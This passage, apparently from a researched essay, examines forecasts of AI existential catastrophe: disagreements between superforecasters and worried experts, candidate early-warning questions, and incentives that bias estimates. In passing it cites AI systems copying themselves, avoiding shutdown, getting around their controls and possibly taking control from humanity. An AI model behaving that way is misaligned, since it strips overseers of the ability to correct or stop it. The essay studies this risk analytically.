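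In some fields, an argument can clearly replace a track record. An engineer, for example, can show that a new bridge will fall without waiting for it to fall. But arguments about AI catastrophe usually have several steps that people can reasonably dispute. If an argument has five steps and each has an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it, there is a 33% chance that all five are right. At 60% per step, the chance is 8%. So an argument can give people good reason to take a danger seriously, and show where two people disagree, without settling which of their probabilities is right.

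People can misunderstand each other even when they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called a 15% chance of AI doom optimistic. The two of them would call someone an optimist only if that person's estimate were about a thousandth of Khan's figure.

### Looking for questions that would settle it sooner

Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, so in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people look for earlier events that would change their minds. Eleven were worried about AI and eleven, mostly superforecasters, were skeptical. Over eight weeks they read, argued and proposed questions, most of which would have answers by 2030. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

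The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six people in that group who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so the arguments made during the project explain little of the decline.

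One of the best questions was whether METR, or a similar group, would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would reduce the disagreement between a typical pair by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Even a good question can do little to narrow a disagreement when both sides give the same chance of a "yes". If you expected the answer to lower your estimate on average, you should have lowered it already. So the gap between the two sides after the answer must, on average, equal the gap today.

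A question is useful when the worried group and the skeptics predict different answers. Suppose the worried group gives an 80% chance that METR finds the dangerous abilities. Its forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100 would rise from 20% to 23% if METR finds them and fall to 8% if not. The skeptics give a 20% chance that METR finds them, and their forecast of catastrophe would rise from 0.12% to 0.4% or fall to 0.05%. The gap between the groups would shrink from about 20 points to 8 if METR finds nothing, and grow to nearly 23 if it finds the abilities. If the two outcomes are weighted equally, the average gap is about 15 points, almost a quarter smaller than the original. The real participants found no question that would narrow the gap nearly as much, mostly because their disagreement about 2100 didn't come from different expectations for 2030.

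The skeptics and the worried group agreed on more than a reader would expect from their headline numbers. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at almost all economically useful thinking by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity, and the worried group gave 40%. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics started from the idea that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived. Test results in 2030 are unlikely to show which starting point is better.

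In another small survey, METR (2025) and the institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would happen if AI research sped up. Such surveys can show where people disagree, but it is too early to know who was right.

Smaller accidents might provide feedback sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the standing panel's survey of May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of happening by 2035, which implies a chance of roughly a third by then. This question is much better for building a track record, although investigators may disagree about whether AI caused a particular disaster.

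The same survey's forecasts of catastrophe will be harder to use. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. At most one of those conditions can come true, so nobody will be able to check the fivefold difference between the two forecasts.

Reports of AI systems breaking rules or getting around their controls are also partial evidence. They can show that a kind of failure is possible, which matters to skeptics who want demonstrations rather than theory. But estimating how often such failures happen requires knowing how many systems were running, how hard people looked and what companies did not disclose. An increase in reports could come from better monitoring, just as more spotters lead to more recorded tornadoes.

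It is harder to estimate the risk of a catastrophe from small accidents. With asteroids, physics connects small impacts to large ones. Nobody knows how many minor AI failures to expect for each disaster, or whether the two have the same causes. The panelists thought a major harm event would most likely come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, but a power failure that kills 50 people might be very weak evidence about whether AI could take control from humanity. Companies will also fix the failures they find, so a long period without accidents could mean that the danger is shrinking or that only unnoticed failures remain.

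### What people gain by publishing a number

When outcomes can't show that a forecaster was wrong, other influences on the forecast matter more. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that these mostly push estimates of risk upward. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that in parts of the AI safety community, giving a high probability of doom has become a sign of commitment.

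Other pressures push estimates of danger down. A company that sells AI has a reason to prefer low estimates, though it may also like forecasts that make its product sound powerful. A skeptic can look sensible every year that no catastrophe happens, and would never be held to account after an extinction. Pressures in either direction don't show which individual forecasters are biased, but they mean that adding more people from the same circle may not bring the average forecast closer to the truth.

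Narayanan and Kapoor also blame the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% if the event happens. They argue that this leads unsure forecasters to choose the higher end of their range. But suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. Their overall probability is about 0.5%, which is high only compared with the lower possibility. Reporting it gives them the best expected score, and it is also the right number to use in a decision.

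Paying people to predict each other's forecasts also has problems. In the tournament, the participants who were best at this gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. That is mild evidence for the lower numbers if careful people independently approach the truth, but if they mostly share the same assumptions, it shows only that they know what their colleagues think. The published medians make this problem worse, because anyone entering a similar contest can now start from them and change little. In the 2023 project, both sides said that one of the most informative things they could learn by 2030 was whether their own peers had changed their minds. Those peers may do so because of new evidence, or only because others did.
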